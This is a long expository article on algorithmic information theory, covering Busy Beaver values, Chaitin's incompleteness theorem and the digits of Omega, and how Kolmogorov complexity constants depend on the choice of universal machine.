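In 1963 Radó called the four-state case "entirely hopeless", but Allen Brady published the solution in 1983. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that runs for 47,176,870 steps before halting. A year later, Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove it to be the longest-running five-state machine that halts. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how an online collaboration, most of whose members had no academic post, completed the proof in 2024. The proof, which the program Coq checks step by step, reduces the 16.7 trillion five-state tables to 181,385,789 machines and determines whether each one halts.

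Running the halting machines was easy, since none takes more than about 47 million steps. The hard part was proving that the others never halt. Thirteen of them needed individual proofs, and one of these enters its endless loop only after more than 5 · 10^51 steps, too many for any computer to simulate one by one.

The notation 10↑↑8 means a tower of eight 10s, each the exponent of the one below it. The six-state record in the table is a tower of 10s whose height is another tower of 10s, of height 10↑↑8. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* dates the machine that set it to June 2025. In 1990 the best six-state machine known ran for about 8.7 quadrillion steps. There are about 2^44 five-state transition tables and 2^56 six-state ones, so 12 extra bits of description are enough to go from 47 million steps with five states to the current six-state record.

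Finding the exact value of S(6) requires solving at least one hard problem in number theory. In June 2024, researchers found a six-state machine now called Antihydra. Whether it halts depends on a question similar to the Collatz conjecture, which says that if we keep halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n by 3n + 1, we always reach 1. The number of undecided six-state machines, counting equivalent ones once, fell from 964 on 8 September 2026 to 797 on 30 September, according to BusyBeaverWiki's newsletter *TMBR* (2026), which attributes much of the month's progress to AI solvers. In the same month, a computation for another machine, nicknamed Space Needle, checked 100 million terms of a sequence for a power of 2 and found none.

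### How slowly the estimates converge

The six-state record shows how long an estimate of K can be wrong, even for a short string. Let N be the number of steps that the record machine takes, and let x be the first 1,000-bit string that no program of fewer than 1,000 bits prints within N steps. It exists because there are fewer than 2^1000 of these programs. A short program can print x by running the record machine to count N and then running all programs of fewer than 1,000 bits for N steps each. This program needs 56 bits for the machine's table, 19 bits for the number 1,000 and some fixed instructions, so K(x) is at most 75 plus a constant. An approximation of K(x) from above would find no program shorter than 1,000 bits during the first N stages. If the fixed instructions take 300 bits, the estimate would stay at least 625 bits too high throughout those stages.

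The sum for Ω converges just as slowly. Andreev's results imply that if we add up the weights of halting programs in the order in which they halt, the number of programs needed to come within 2^(-n) of Ω is at most B(n) and at least the largest number whose prefix-free complexity is at most n, both up to a constant shift in n. The lower bound lags behind B by a shift of only slightly more than log n. The same bounds hold for any computable series of non-negative fractions whose sum is algorithmically random, so running the programs in a different order would not help much.

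### Strings that give no help with their own complexity

The conditional complexity C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that prints y when given x as input. So C(C(x)|x) measures how much information about C(x) is missing from x. If C were computable, this quantity would be bounded by a constant, because one program could compute C(x) from any x. For a string x of n bits, it is at most about log n, because C(x) is at most about n and can be written in about log n bits.

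Gács proved in 1974 that this maximum is nearly attained: for every n, some n-bit string x has C(C(x)|x) of at least log n − log log n, up to a constant. Bauwens and Shen (2012), in *Complexity of complexity and strings with maximal plain and prefix Kolmogorov complexity*, removed the log log n term and proved the same for K. A program that computes C(x) from such an x must therefore be almost as long as C(x) written in binary. These strings need not be simple, since they can have complexity of at least about n/2.

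Their proof uses a game on a board with a column for each n-bit string and a row for each possible complexity from 0 to n − 1. White places a token in column x and row i to give x a new description of i bits. Black places a token there when Black discovers that x already has a program of i bits. Black may also shade the cell when Black discovers a program of fewer than log n − 1 bits that computes i from x. Fewer than n/2 programs are that short, so Black can never shade more than half of a column. Each player may place at most 2^i tokens in row i. A white token survives if its cell is unshaded and no black token is below it in its column.

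White starts at the top of a column and moves down to the next unshaded cell whenever Black shades the current one. Since Black cannot shade the whole column, Black can win there only by placing a token below White's. White then moves to another column. Black has at most 1 + 2 + ... + 2^(n−1) = 2^n − 1 tokens, one fewer than the number of columns, so in the end a white token survives in some column x and row i. White also stays within the limit, because every lost token in row i has a black token below it, and Black has at most 2^i − 1 tokens below that row.

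A program can play White's side, so x has a description of about i bits. There is no black token below White's, so x has no shorter description, and C(x) is i up to a constant. The cell is unshaded, so no program of fewer than log n − 1 bits computes i from x. This version assumes that the programs for x are given n, but Bauwens and Shen remove that assumption by playing on the boards for all lengths at once.

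For a string of a million bits, log n is about 20. The constant in the theorem may be larger than that, in which case the theorem is informative only for much longer strings. The strings it describes are also rare. Most strings have a complexity within a few bits of their length, and a program can compute C(x) from such an x if it is given that small difference.

### Short lists that contain a short program

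A program can list candidates for C(x) by listing every number up to |x| plus a constant. Beigel and others proved that if a program's list always contains C(x), then for every sufficiently large n, the list for some string of length n has at least cn entries, where c is a positive constant.

Bauwens, Makhlin and colleagues (2013), in *Short lists with short programs in short time*, proved that an algorithm can compute, for every x, a list of |x|² candidates that includes a program for x at most a constant number of bits longer than the shortest. The trivial list, which contains every string up to about the length of x, has about 2^|x| entries. For a million-bit string, the shorter list has a trillion candidates instead of about 2^1,000,000. Its size is essentially the best possible, because every computable list with this property has at least a constant times |x|² entries for infinitely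 many x.

The construction resembles the proof of the coding theorem, in which a program assigns codewords as it discovers halting programs. Here, each string x starts with a fixed list of |x|² possible codewords, which we can compute without running any programs. We then dovetail all programs, and whenever we find a k-bit program for x, we assign x an unused codeword of about k bits from its list. The lists overlap, so earlier assignments could use up all of x's codewords of that length. The proof shows that suitably chosen lists spread out enough to prevent this, even though we cannot undo an assignment or know later requests in advance. As in the earlier proof, a machine can decode the codewords by repeating the process. Adding this machine's prefix to the codewords on x's list gives candidate programs for U.

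The dovetailing is needed only for decoding, so we can produce the list without waiting for any program to halt. Finding the short program on the list does require waiting, because if we run all the candidates and note which ones print x, a shorter candidate may still be running.

Bauwens, Makhlin and their co-authors also constructed lists in polynomial time, with running time bounded by a fixed power of |x|. These lists contain a program within about log |x| bits of the shortest. Jason Teutsch reduced the excess to a constant, and Marius Zimand reduced the length of Teutsch's lists to slightly more than |x|^6, which is still more than 10^36 candidates for a million-bit string. Zimand (2013), in *Linear list-approximation for short programs*, showed that a program with access to a few random bits needs only a list of length proportional to |x|, which no deterministic program can achieve.

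If the list must contain a program of exactly the shortest length, its required size depends on the reference machine. On some universal machines, |x|² candidates are again enough. On others, every computable list must contain at least a fixed fraction of 2^|x| candidates for infinitely many x.

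## What axioms can prove about complexity and Omega

No program can compute K(x) for every x, and Chaitin showed that proofs are limited too: each axiom system has a bound above which it cannot prove a lower bound on K(x) for any particular string x. An axiom system here is a set of axioms and rules of inference for which a program can check any proof. A program can therefore list all the theorems by checking every possible proof in turn. The usual example is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, from which nearly all of current mathematics follows.

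Chaitin's incompleteness theorem applies to any such system T that includes basic arithmetic and is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements. For each T, there is a number L such that T cannot prove "K(x) > L" for any string x. Yet "K(x) > L" is true for all but finitely many strings, because at most 2^L strings have a program of L bits or fewer.

The proof uses the search from the previous section, but the program searches the theorems of T instead of computing K. Suppose a program of t bits lists the theorems of T. We add s bits of instructions to look for a theorem of the form "K(x) > L" and print the x in the first one found. The number L takes at most 2 log L + 1 bits. If this program printed a string x, then K(x) would be at most t + s + 2 log L + 1, and also greater than L, since T proves only truths. This is impossible when L is at least as large as that sum, so the search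 never ends and T has no such theorem.

If t is 5,000, Bédard's illustrative figure for ZFC, and s is 1,000, then L = 6,025 is large enough. If x is the result of 6,100 coin tosses, "K(x) > 6,025" is false with probability at most 2^(-75), but ZFC cannot prove it whether or not it is true. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) estimates that L is at most about 100,000 for most natural choices of axioms and machine.

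The theorem holds even if T is not sound, as long as T is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its opposite. If "K(x) > L" is false, some program of length at most L prints x, and T can prove this by following the program's run step by step. A consistent T therefore proves no false statement of this form. *On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* (2016) adds that an algorithm can compute a suitable L from the axioms.

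Kritchman and Raz used Chaitin's theorem to prove Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Counting shows that at least one string of L + 1 bits has complexity above L. If exactly one did, T could find short programs for all the others and so prove that the remaining string is complex, contradicting Chaitin's theorem. So there are at least two. To rule out exactly two in the same way, T must first prove that there are at least two, which requires proving its own consistency. If T could do that, it could go on to three, four and so on, until it falsely proved that even the string of all 0s is complex. *Auto formalisation of Chaitin and of the surprise incompleteness Theorem* (2026) recasts the argument for machine checking and compares it to removing a heap of sand grain by grain.

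### Axioms from coin tosses

Coin tosses can give us truths that the axioms can't prove, and we could add these as new axioms. *The axiomatic power of Kolmogorov complexity* (Bienvenu, Romashchenko and colleagues, 2013) examines this proposal for Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. We toss a coin n times and adopt the axiom "C(x) ≥ n − 1000" for the resulting string x. The axiom is false with probability below 2^(-1000), and for large n Peano arithmetic can't prove it.

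It also almost never helps prove a statement φ, chosen in advance, that Peano arithmetic cannot already prove. Suppose φ followed from the new axiom for more than a fraction 2^(-1000) of the strings x. Peano arithmetic proves that the axiom fails for at most that fraction, so it proves that the axiom holds for at least one of these strings. Since the axiom implies φ for each of them, Peano arithmetic already proves φ. The proof without the new axiom may be much longer, though, because it has to go through all the cases. Bienvenu and colleagues show that random axioms can shorten some proofs drastically unless the complexity classes NP and PSPACE are equal, which few researchers expect.

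Carefully chosen strings are far more useful. Let r_n be the first string of n bits, in alphabetical order, with C(r_n) ≥ n, and take that inequality as an axiom. We can then run programs until we have found a program shorter than n bits for every earlier n-bit string. For some constant c, any program shorter than n − c bits that is still running at that point will run forever, because if it halted, its halting time would give a description of r_n shorter than n bits. This one axiom therefore settles halting for all programs of up to about n bits. But the probability of finding r_n by tossing coins is tiny.

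### How many digits of Omega the axioms settle

The digits of Ω have a similar ceiling. Let p be a program that specifies T's list of theorems, and suppose T proves the values of at least |p| + C digits of Ω, not necessarily consecutive, for some number C. A machine can read p, list theorems until it has found that many digits, and note the position n of the last one. It then reads the missing digits up to n directly from its input. If r is the prefix that makes U imitate this machine, we have described the first n digits of Ω in

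|r| + |p| + (n − |p| − C) = n + |r| − C

bits. The complexity of these digits is greater than n − c for a fixed c, so C is less than |r| + c. Since r has to specify C, it grows with C, but only logarithmically, and a large enough C gives a contradiction. So T settles at most H(T) + C digits, where H(T) is the length of the shortest such p.

Solovay (1999), in *A Version of Ω for which ZFC cannot Predict a Single Bit*, reports that Chaitin obtained C = 15,328 for a machine written in LISP. The argument requires only that T never prove that a program halts when it does not, a condition called 1-consistency. Calude (2002), in *Chaitin Ω numbers, Solovay machines, and Gödel incompleteness*, objects that the bound is not computable, because H(T) is not. But any known program that lists T's theorems gives an upper bound on H(T), and therefore an explicit, though loose, limit.

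### A machine whose Omega defeats ZFC

For some universal machines, ZFC cannot prove the value of any digit of the halting probability. Solovay starts from a universal machine V and builds a machine U. When the input is 0 followed by a string s, U does what V does on s, which makes U universal. When the input begins with 1, U lists the theorems of ZFC until it finds one that gives a digit of U's own halting probability, Ω_U. The recursion theorem, a standard result, allows U's program to refer to itself in this way. U then uses the inputs that begin with 1 to make that theorem false.

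Suppose the theorem is "the third digit is 1", and the first three digits of Ω_U are 011, so that Ω_U is between 3/8 and 1/2. U dovetails its own programs until the total weight of those that have halted passes 3/8. It then halts on the input 101, a 1 followed by the first two digits. That adds 1/8 and takes the total past 1/2, so the digits cannot be 011. The inputs 100, 110 and 111 rule out 001, 101 and 111 in the same way. The third digit is therefore 0, so ZFC has proved a false statement.

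If ZFC is 1-consistent, then it does not prove the value of any digit of Ω_U, and U searches forever on every input that begins with 1. Hence Ω_U is exactly half of Ω_V, and the first digit of Ω_U is 0. This proof that the first digit is 0 assumes that ZFC is 1-consistent, which ZFC cannot prove.

Calude extended the construction to every Omega number, showing that each is the halting probability of some machine for which ZFC can prove the opening run of 1s but no later bits. A leading 1 is always provable, because we can run programs until the total weight of those that have halted exceeds 1/2. Proving a 0 requires an upper bound on Omega, and so a proof that certain programs never halt. For example, a number between 3/4 and 7/8 begins with 110, and for such a machine ZFC can prove at most the two 1s.

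The same number is also the halting probability of other machines, for which ZFC settles as many digits as we like. What axioms can prove about the number's digits or its randomness therefore depends on how we describe it. *Every Computably Enumerable Random Real Is Provably Computably Enumerable Random* (2008) shows that Peano arithmetic can prove each Omega number random when given a suitable machine. It also constructs a universal machine from which Peano arithmetic cannot prove that the halting probability is random.

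These facts also apply to equations in whole numbers. Chaitin constructed one, in which some exponents are unknowns, that has infinitely many solutions for a given n exactly when the nth digit of Ω is 1. Calude combines this construction with Solovay's machine to get an equation that has only finitely many solutions, though ZFC cannot prove this. According to Raatikainen's *Algorithmic Information Theory and Undecidability* (2000), Chaitin's equation has 17,000 variables and fills about 200 pages.

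### Ten pounds of axioms

Chaitin drew large conclusions from these theorems. In 1982 he wrote that he would like to say that "ten pounds of axioms" cannot yield a twenty-pound theorem. In *The Halting Probability Omega* (Chaitin, 2006), he argued that proving N digits of Ω takes N bits of axioms, so mathematics has infinite complexity and each axiom system captures only a finite part of it. *The Limits of Mathematics* goes further and calls the digits of Ω "true for no reason", since Chaitin took the reason for a mathematical truth to be its proof. He therefore wanted mathematicians to adopt new axioms because they are useful, as physicists adopt laws, and gave versions of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproven conjecture, as an example.

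Panu Raatikainen's *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem* (1998) disputes the link between L and the strength of the axioms. It numbers the Turing machines and defines the complexity of x as the smallest number of a machine that prints x. One numbering assigns 0 to a machine that searches ZFC for a proof that some string has complexity above 0. The lowest possible L is then 0 for both ZFC and the weakest arithmetic. Another numbering puts a huge block of machines that obviously print nothing before the first one that prints "1". Even a weak theory can then prove that "1" has enormous complexity, while its own axioms have complexity 1.

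These numberings are artificial, as Raatikainen grants, but other examples do not depend on them. Adding complicated definitions to a list of axioms raises the list's complexity without changing what it proves about complexity. Adding a long enough finite list of true statements that particular programs never halt to weak arithmetic raises L above its value for second-order arithmetic, a system that covers nearly all ordinary mathematics. The extended theory still proves hardly any of that mathematics.

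Raatikainen traces the lowest L to the first program that never halts but whose non-halting the axioms cannot prove. This condition is not quite sufficient, because the axioms might still prove that the program would print "0" if it halted, which would rule it out as a program for any other string. Bienvenu and colleagues construct a program for which Peano arithmetic cannot rule out any output. If that program has k bits, Peano arithmetic cannot prove that any string has complexity above k. The limit depends on a single program and has little to do with how much mathematics the axioms cover.

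Chaitin's inequality still holds. For a fixed machine, L is at most H(T) plus a constant, so short axioms do limit L. Raatikainen's strange numberings make that constant huge but do not violate the inequality. The converse, that more complex axioms prove more, is false.

The claim that some truths have no reason is weaker. In a mailing-list post, *interpretation of Chaitin's work*, Raatikainen (2006) points out that every digit of Ω is provable in some axiom system, and that a simple theorem can need axioms more complex than itself. Solovay's machine provides another objection. ZFC cannot prove that the first digit of this machine's Ω is 0, but the digit is 0 for a good reason, namely that the machine never halts on half of its inputs.

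Some truths are harder to prove than the digits of Ω. If Peano arithmetic is extended with every true statement that a particular program never halts, the resulting system determines every digit of Ω. Raatikainen notes that even this system cannot prove the Paris–Harrington theorem, a fairly simple statement in finite combinatorics.

### Weighing theories

Chaitin's heuristic principle is that no theory proves a sentence that weighs more than the theory. Whether this is true depends on how weight is measured. It fails for Kolmogorov complexity, because basic arithmetic proves n = n for every number n, including numbers with a million incompressible digits. In 1992 Chaitin restricted the principle to theorems that assert the complexity of a specific object, which, as Salehi remarks, just restates Chaitin's incompleteness theorem.

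In 2005 Calude and Jürgensen proposed measuring a sentence's weight as its complexity minus its length, so that long but simple theorems would weigh little. Salehi refutes the proposal with sentences of the form "if a contradiction holds, then S", which every theory proves for any S. The added words change the length and the complexity by at most a constant, so if S weighs far more than the theory, the whole sentence does too.

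Salehi then constructs scales that work. With all sentences listed as ψ_1, ψ_2, ψ_3, …, the weight of a theory is the sum of 2^(-n) over all n for which it proves ψ_n. A theory that proves everything another one does weighs at least as much, and two theories weigh the same only if they prove the same sentences. No program can compute such a scale in general. A sentence is a law of logic exactly if its negation weighs the same as a contradiction, so a program that computed the weights would decide which sentences are laws of logic, which is impossible. The weight of a theory T encodes its list of theorems as a number, and reading off from it that T does not prove ψ_n requires already knowing this.

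The principle also holds for the lowest L. If this value is higher for theory A than for theory B, then A proves some "K(x) > n" that B does not. But L is a whole number, and infinitely many theories of different strength lie between some weak arithmetic and Peano arithmetic, so many of them share the same value.

Porter (2021), in *Revisiting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, looks for a partial vindication in the results of Bienvenu and colleagues. The axioms "C(r_n) ≥ n" gain strength in step with n, since each settles which programs of up to about n bits halt but cannot prove that any string has complexity above n plus a constant. This match fails if we weaken each axiom only slightly, to "C(r_n) ≥ n − c log n" for a suitable constant c. Even all the weakened axioms together no longer prove every true statement that a program never halts.

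### Could anything supply the missing information?

Gödel did not think his theorems put any question out of reach, because he believed mathematicians keep finding new axioms by insight, which no machine can imitate. Levin's *Forbidden Information* (2013) takes this possibility seriously. A task that no program can do may still be possible by other means. For example, no program can produce incompressible strings of every length, but rolling dice does so easily. Levin describes an artificial theory that no program can extend to settle every question consistently, although choosing randomly between pairs of axioms does so with 99 percent probability.

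The mutual information of two strings, K(a) + K(b) − K(a, b), is the number of bits saved by describing them together. Levin considers a program that answers some yes-or-no questions, runs forever on others, and can imitate every other program of this kind. However the missing answers for n-bit questions are filled in, the full list of answers shares nearly n bits of information with the opening digits of Ω. A consistent completion of Peano arithmetic supplies such a list, even if some of its theorems are false. Computation cannot increase information about a specific sequence, and coin tosses gain k bits only with a probability of about 2^(-k). So a program with access to a coin finds such a list with a probability of roughly 2^(-n).

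Levin proposes the Independence Postulate to cover every other method, including insight. If an n-bit mathematical statement defines one sequence, and k bits of instructions locate another in the physical world, then the two share fewer than n + k + c bits of information, for a small constant c. Levin argues that we explain complicated processes by simpler ones, which are deterministic or random, and neither kind can create such information. Any source of it would have to be an elementary process with no further explanation. He admits that nobody can prove that no such source exists, and compares the postulate to the impossibility of drawing power from uniform heat.

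*Deep Π⁰₁ Classes* (2014) concludes that, given Levin's postulate, no physical means can produce a completion of Peano arithmetic, but notes that Levin never fully specifies what counts as physically obtainable. The postulate allows new axioms that settle any particular question, since it always permits a few bits of information. It contradicts only Gödel's larger hope that insight could eventually settle every question.

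## How much the numbers depend on the chosen machine

Chaitin's limit L, like every other specific number in the theory, depends on the reference machine. By the invariance theorem, switching machines changes an object's complexity by at most a constant, but the theorem does not limit the size of that constant, which may exceed the complexity we want to measure.

Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives an extreme case. Let s be the result of a million coin tosses, and let U_nice be a simple universal machine, on which m(s) is almost certainly about 2^(-1000000). The machine U_bad prints s if the first bit of its input is 0, and otherwise runs the rest of the input on U_nice. U_bad is also universal, but on it m(s) is more than 1/2.

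Nobody would choose U_bad. The practical question is how much the machines that people might reasonably choose disagree.

### Hundreds of bits or tens

Kolmogorov guessed that the choice of machine changes the complexity by hundreds of bits, which hardly matters for a long text. His department at Moscow State University ran experiments in which people guessed how literary passages continued, and obtained upper estimates of between 0.9 and 1.4 bits per letter. For a novel of three million letters, that range is 1.5 million bits wide, far more than the few hundred bits due to the machine.

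Levin (1977), in *On a concrete method of assigning complexity measures*, which Kolmogorov presented for publication, set a stricter standard. Levin noted that Kolmogorov had not explained how to choose the machine, and that complexity often appears in an exponent. In such cases, Levin argued, a practically acceptable constant is in the tens of bits. A constant of only a few bits would be ideal, but it would require a very explicit idea of what makes a machine natural.

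Bauwens and colleagues illustrate the problem with statistical evidence. Like the alternating string in the coin puzzle, a run of 1,000 zeros is suspicious because it is simple as well as improbable. To combine the two properties, Bauwens and colleagues adapt the Bonferroni correction, which statisticians use when many different events would have been equally surprising. It multiplies the probability of the observed event by the number of such events. About 2^C(A) events are at least as simple as an event A, so the effective p-value is

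2^C(A) · Pr[A],

where Pr[A] is the probability of A if the coin is fair, or more generally if the hypothesis under test is true. The smaller the value, the stronger the evidence. An event with complexity 100 and probability 2^(-1000) has an effective p-value of 2^(-900), so it is weaker evidence than one with complexity 1,000 and probability 2^(-2000), which has 2^(-1000).

Suppose the rule that links the results to π in Levin's story of the rigged elections has a complexity of 30 bits on one machine and 80 bits on another.

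| Elections | Probability if the count is honest | Effective p-value, 30 bits | Effective p-value, 80 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2^(-50) | 2^(-20), about one in a million | 2^30, no evidence |
| 300 | 2^(-498) | 2^(-468) | 2^(-418) |

The extra 50 bits multiply the effective p-value by about 10^15 in both rows. This turns strong evidence into none with 30 elections, but with 300 there is no reasonable doubt on either machine. Bauwens and colleagues see no practical hope of basing a formal standard for statistical proof in court on any specific complexity function. They mention a proposal by Yuri Gurevich and Grant Passmore to allow only events that a restricted language can describe. They also suggest, half seriously, replacing 2^(-C(x)) with the probabilities that large language models assign to texts, though people would then have to agree on a model and its training data.

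### The machines that people have built

Levin described a way to construct concrete complexity measures, and expected them to differ from other natural measures by at most a few hundred bits, perhaps only tens. Chaitin later defined complexity with his own versions of the programming language LISP and wrote out in full the programs behind several theorems. According to Bauwens and colleagues, nobody seems to have made essential use of either system since.

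The constant C in Chaitin's limit on how many digits of Ω a set of axioms can settle varies greatly with the language. It is 7,581 in one version of *The Limits of Mathematics*, 3,689 in the alternative version, which uses a different LISP, and 15,328 in the version whose figure Solovay quoted. Of the 7,581 bits, 4,431 come from the proof that Ω is incompressible and 3,150 are the length of the program that searches the theorems.

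Tromp (2006), in *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic*, looked for the smallest suitable languages. Combinatory logic builds expressions from the symbols S and K by applying one expression to another. Two rules are enough to carry out any computation: K M N becomes M, and S M N L becomes M L (N L). Tromp writes S as 00, K as 01 and each application as 1, so S(KSS) becomes 10011010000. The lambda calculus, a closely related language, builds everything from functions, and an interpreter for it written in the language itself takes 210 bits. Tromp gives 5,495 bits for a universal Turing machine designed by the physicist Roger Penrose and 1,269 for an interpreter in Brainfuck, a language with eight instructions.

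Bauwens and colleagues cite a later version of Tromp's work, in which the universal program for combinatory logic takes 425 bits. On that system,

K(x, y) ≤ K(x) + K(y|x*) + 1,876,

where x* is the shortest program for x. To describe the pair, we give x* and then a program that prints y with the help of x*. The 1,876 bits are the instructions for combining the two. They have to recover x* itself and not just its output, which requires finding the point in the input where x* ends. In the 2006 paper the constant was 2,288, and the instructions contained a complete simulator of the lambda calculus. Chaitin's program for the same theorem took 2,872 bits with the help of a built-in LISP command for running other programs, and 2,104 after he added another command. A built-in command makes the program shorter by moving part of the work into the machine.

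Even on Tromp's concise machines, the constants are larger than many of the strings one might want to measure. The 2006 paper gives an upper bound on the prefix-free complexity of a string, which is the length of a self-delimiting copy of the string plus 413 bits. For a 64-bit string, such as either of the coin records at the start, this bound is 492 bits, most of which are instructions for reading the copy.

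Tromp also proved the first invariance theorem with explicit numbers. Complexity in the lambda calculus is at most 130 bits higher than in combinatory logic, and complexity in combinatory logic is at most 617 bits higher than in the lambda calculus. So if one string is more complex than another by over 747 bits in one language, it is also more complex in the other. For smaller differences, the theorem does not determine which string is more complex in the other language.

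These constants fit Kolmogorov's guess, but the two languages are unusually similar, since combinatory logic is essentially part of the lambda calculus. Bauwens and colleagues offer a rough comparison for ordinary programming languages. The constant for two languages is the length of the shortest interpreter for one written in the other. When computers had 32 kilobytes of memory, an interpreter or compiler for a language like Pascal could fit into several kilobytes, which suggests constants of 10^4 to 10^5 bits, the size Kolmogorov had hoped to avoid. For the novel of three million letters, at one bit per letter, a constant of 10^5 bits would be only about 3 percent of the total.

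### Building small constants into the machine

Unspecified constants are a nuisance for mathematicians who use complexity to prove other theorems. Suppose that for every n, at most 2^(0.99n) strings of length n are forbidden. Levin's result on complex sequences implies that some infinite sequence contains no forbidden string longer than some length c, but the proof does not give c. Calculating c for a specific machine would produce a huge value. Other proofs of the same fact avoid complexity or use it without unspecified constants.

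Bauwens and colleagues therefore suggest adapting the machine to the proof. Suppose we need C(A(x)) to be only slightly larger than C(x), where A is some computable operation, such as reversing a string. From an optimal machine U we build U′, which outputs U(p) on input 1p and A(U′(p)) on input 0p. The extra 1 raises every complexity by at most one bit, and applying A now adds at most one bit. With 10-bit codes instead of single bits, one machine can have short instructions for a hundred chosen operations. The theorem on pairs for plain complexity then has constants of at most 30, apart from terms logarithmic in the complexity.

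Small constants in the standard theorems therefore do not prove that a machine is natural. A designer can build a machine with small constants for any finite list of such theorems, and that machine may still give a short program to some arbitrary string.

### Universal and optimal machines

Bédard's machine that reads programs as runs of 1s can simulate all others, but the invariance theorem does not hold for it. The same is true of a machine Vitányi describes, which runs a program q only if its input is q written twice, and prints 0 on any other input. A 1,000-bit program takes 2,000 bits on this machine, so every complexity doubles, except that of the string 0, and no constant bounds the increase.

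A machine is optimal if its complexities exceed those of any other machine by at most a constant, which may depend on the other machine but not on the string. Kolmogorov proved this property in his fundamental theorem. Solomonoff also required that the machine imitate any other machine after reading a fixed prefix, which is what "universal" means here. Every universal machine is optimal, but not every optimal machine is universal. For example, a universal machine for plain programs can be modified to accept only inputs of even length, with a 1 in front of each odd-length program and 01 in front of each even-length one. The programs grow by at most two bits, so the modified machine is still optimal. It is not universal, because a universal machine must be able to imitate a machine that halts on every input, so after some prefix it must halt whatever follows, including on inputs of odd length.

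Some textbooks require the reference machine to be optimal, and others require it to be universal. Bauwens and colleagues prove that for every optimal machine D, some universal machine gives every string the same plain complexity as D does, so the choice does not affect the possible values. We can build this universal machine by modifying D. A program that begins with d zeros is compressible, since we can describe it by giving d and the remaining bits. For large enough d, this description, along with an instruction to run the program it describes, is shorter than the program. So a program beginning with d zeros is never the shortest one for its output. We can delete all these programs and let inputs that begin with d zeros run on a universal machine instead. If d is large enough, the new programs are too long to lower any complexity.

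The same holds for prefix-free machines, where a single program that is not the shortest for its output leaves enough room. Any theorem about only the values of K that is true for all universal machines is therefore true for all optimal ones.

The distinction matters for algorithmic probability, which depends on all the programs for a string and not just the shortest. On a universal prefix-free machine, every m(x) is an Omega number, so its digits are random. J. Miller suggested an example of an optimal machine where every m(x) is an exact power of 2. We start with a universal machine U and estimate K(x) from above by dovetailing. Whenever the estimate for x falls to some number k, we request codewords for x of lengths k + 1, k + 2 and so on, leaving out any length already requested. In the end x has exactly one codeword of every length above K(x), and their total weight is

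2^(-(K(x)+1)) + 2^(-(K(x)+2)) + 2^(-(K(x)+3)) + ... = 2^(-K(x)).

By the Kraft–Chaitin lemma, some machine meets all the requests, because the sum of 2^(-K(x)) over all strings is at most 1. This machine gives each string a complexity one bit higher than U does, so it is optimal. If K(x) is 20 on U, then m(x) on the new machine is 2^(-20), which in binary has 19 zeros and then a single 1 after the binary point. The machine cannot be universal, because its values of m(x) are not random. However, its halting probability, the sum of all these powers of 2, is an Omega number.

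The choice of universal machine can affect more than the size of the complexity values. On some universal machines, the plain complexity of every string is even, and on others it is always odd. Bauwens and colleagues also cite a more serious difference, which Andrei Muchnik and Semyon Positselsky proved. On some prefix-free universal machines, we can answer any halting question using only the answers to a list of questions, fixed in advance, of the form "is K(x) less than n?" On others this is impossible, because some of the questions have to depend on earlier answers.

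### Letting the machines rank one another

Müller tried to avoid choosing a machine by assigning each one a probability. U_bad can imitate U_nice after reading a single bit, but U_nice needs about a million bits to imitate U_bad, because the instructions must include s. If unnatural machines are generally hard to imitate, a process in which machines imitate one another at random should rarely reach them.

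After a machine U reads one bit, it processes the rest of the input as another machine would. Each universal machine therefore has two successors, one for 0 and one for 1, and at least one of them is universal. Müller studied a random walk that moves from each universal machine to a universal successor, choosing by coin toss if both are universal. The walk does not settle into a pattern in which it spends a fixed share of its time at each machine. If it did, those shares would be a natural weighting of machines, and the average of m(x) under that weighting would be an algorithmic probability that does not depend on a choice of machine.

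But the walk never settles. Müller constructs an endless sequence of different universal machines M_1, M_2, M_3 and so on. M_i reads i bits and behaves like a fixed universal machine U if they are all 0, and like M_(i+1) otherwise. Each M_i is universal, because i zeros turn it into U. A walk that starts at M_1 continues along the sequence forever with probability

1/2 · 3/4 · 7/8 · 15/16 · ... ≈ 0.289.

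So the walk has a positive chance of never returning to its starting point. Since every universal machine can reach every other, this holds for any starting machine, and the share of time the walk spends at any given machine tends to 0. Müller compares the construction to a computer virus that makes slightly modified copies of itself.

The walk does settle on some smaller collections of machines. In Müller's example, every machine in the collection switches to the same universal machine V whenever a certain string u appears in the input, so the walk keeps returning to V. V then has a probability of at least 2^(-|u|), but only because of how we chose the collection. Other choices of u and V give other probabilities.

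Müller's second argument gives a reason why no collection of machines could be the natural one. We can apply any computable renaming of strings, such as exchanging 0s and 1s, to the output of every machine in a collection. The links between the machines stay the same, so the renamed collection is as good a candidate as the original. If the collection already contains all renamed versions of its machines, then a string must have the same probability as every string we can rename it to. There are infinitely many of these, so they would all have probability 0. Müller's physical example is the complexity of the state of a gas in a box. To assign one, we first have to encode the state as a string, and we may list the particles' positions before their velocities or the other way round. Switching between these encodings is a renaming of this kind.

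Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the constants must fail, but his theorems establish this only for his random walk. The general claim rests on an analogy. Calling one renaming more natural than another because it is simpler requires a measure of complexity, which again depends on a machine. This applies even to a renaming that swaps s with "0", which seems as contrived as U_bad.

Other proposals are circular in the same way. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls Müller's attempt "remarkable but unsuccessful" and considers admitting only machines that can imitate, and be imitated by, a fixed reference machine using short programs. This would exclude U_bad if the reference machine were U_nice, but we would still have to choose the reference machine. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) averages over universal machines. If the average includes all of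 them, a single machine could also have produced the resulting probabilities, so the choice of a machine becomes a choice of weights.

### When a difference in complexity means something

Some authors conclude that only statements true for every universal machine count. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes this as standard practice in algorithmic information theory and adopts it for a theory of physics that predicts only what does not depend on the machine. The main theorems hold for every universal machine. For example, K is always uncomputable, and for strings of up to n bits, C(x, y) is at most C(x) + C(y) plus a constant times log n.

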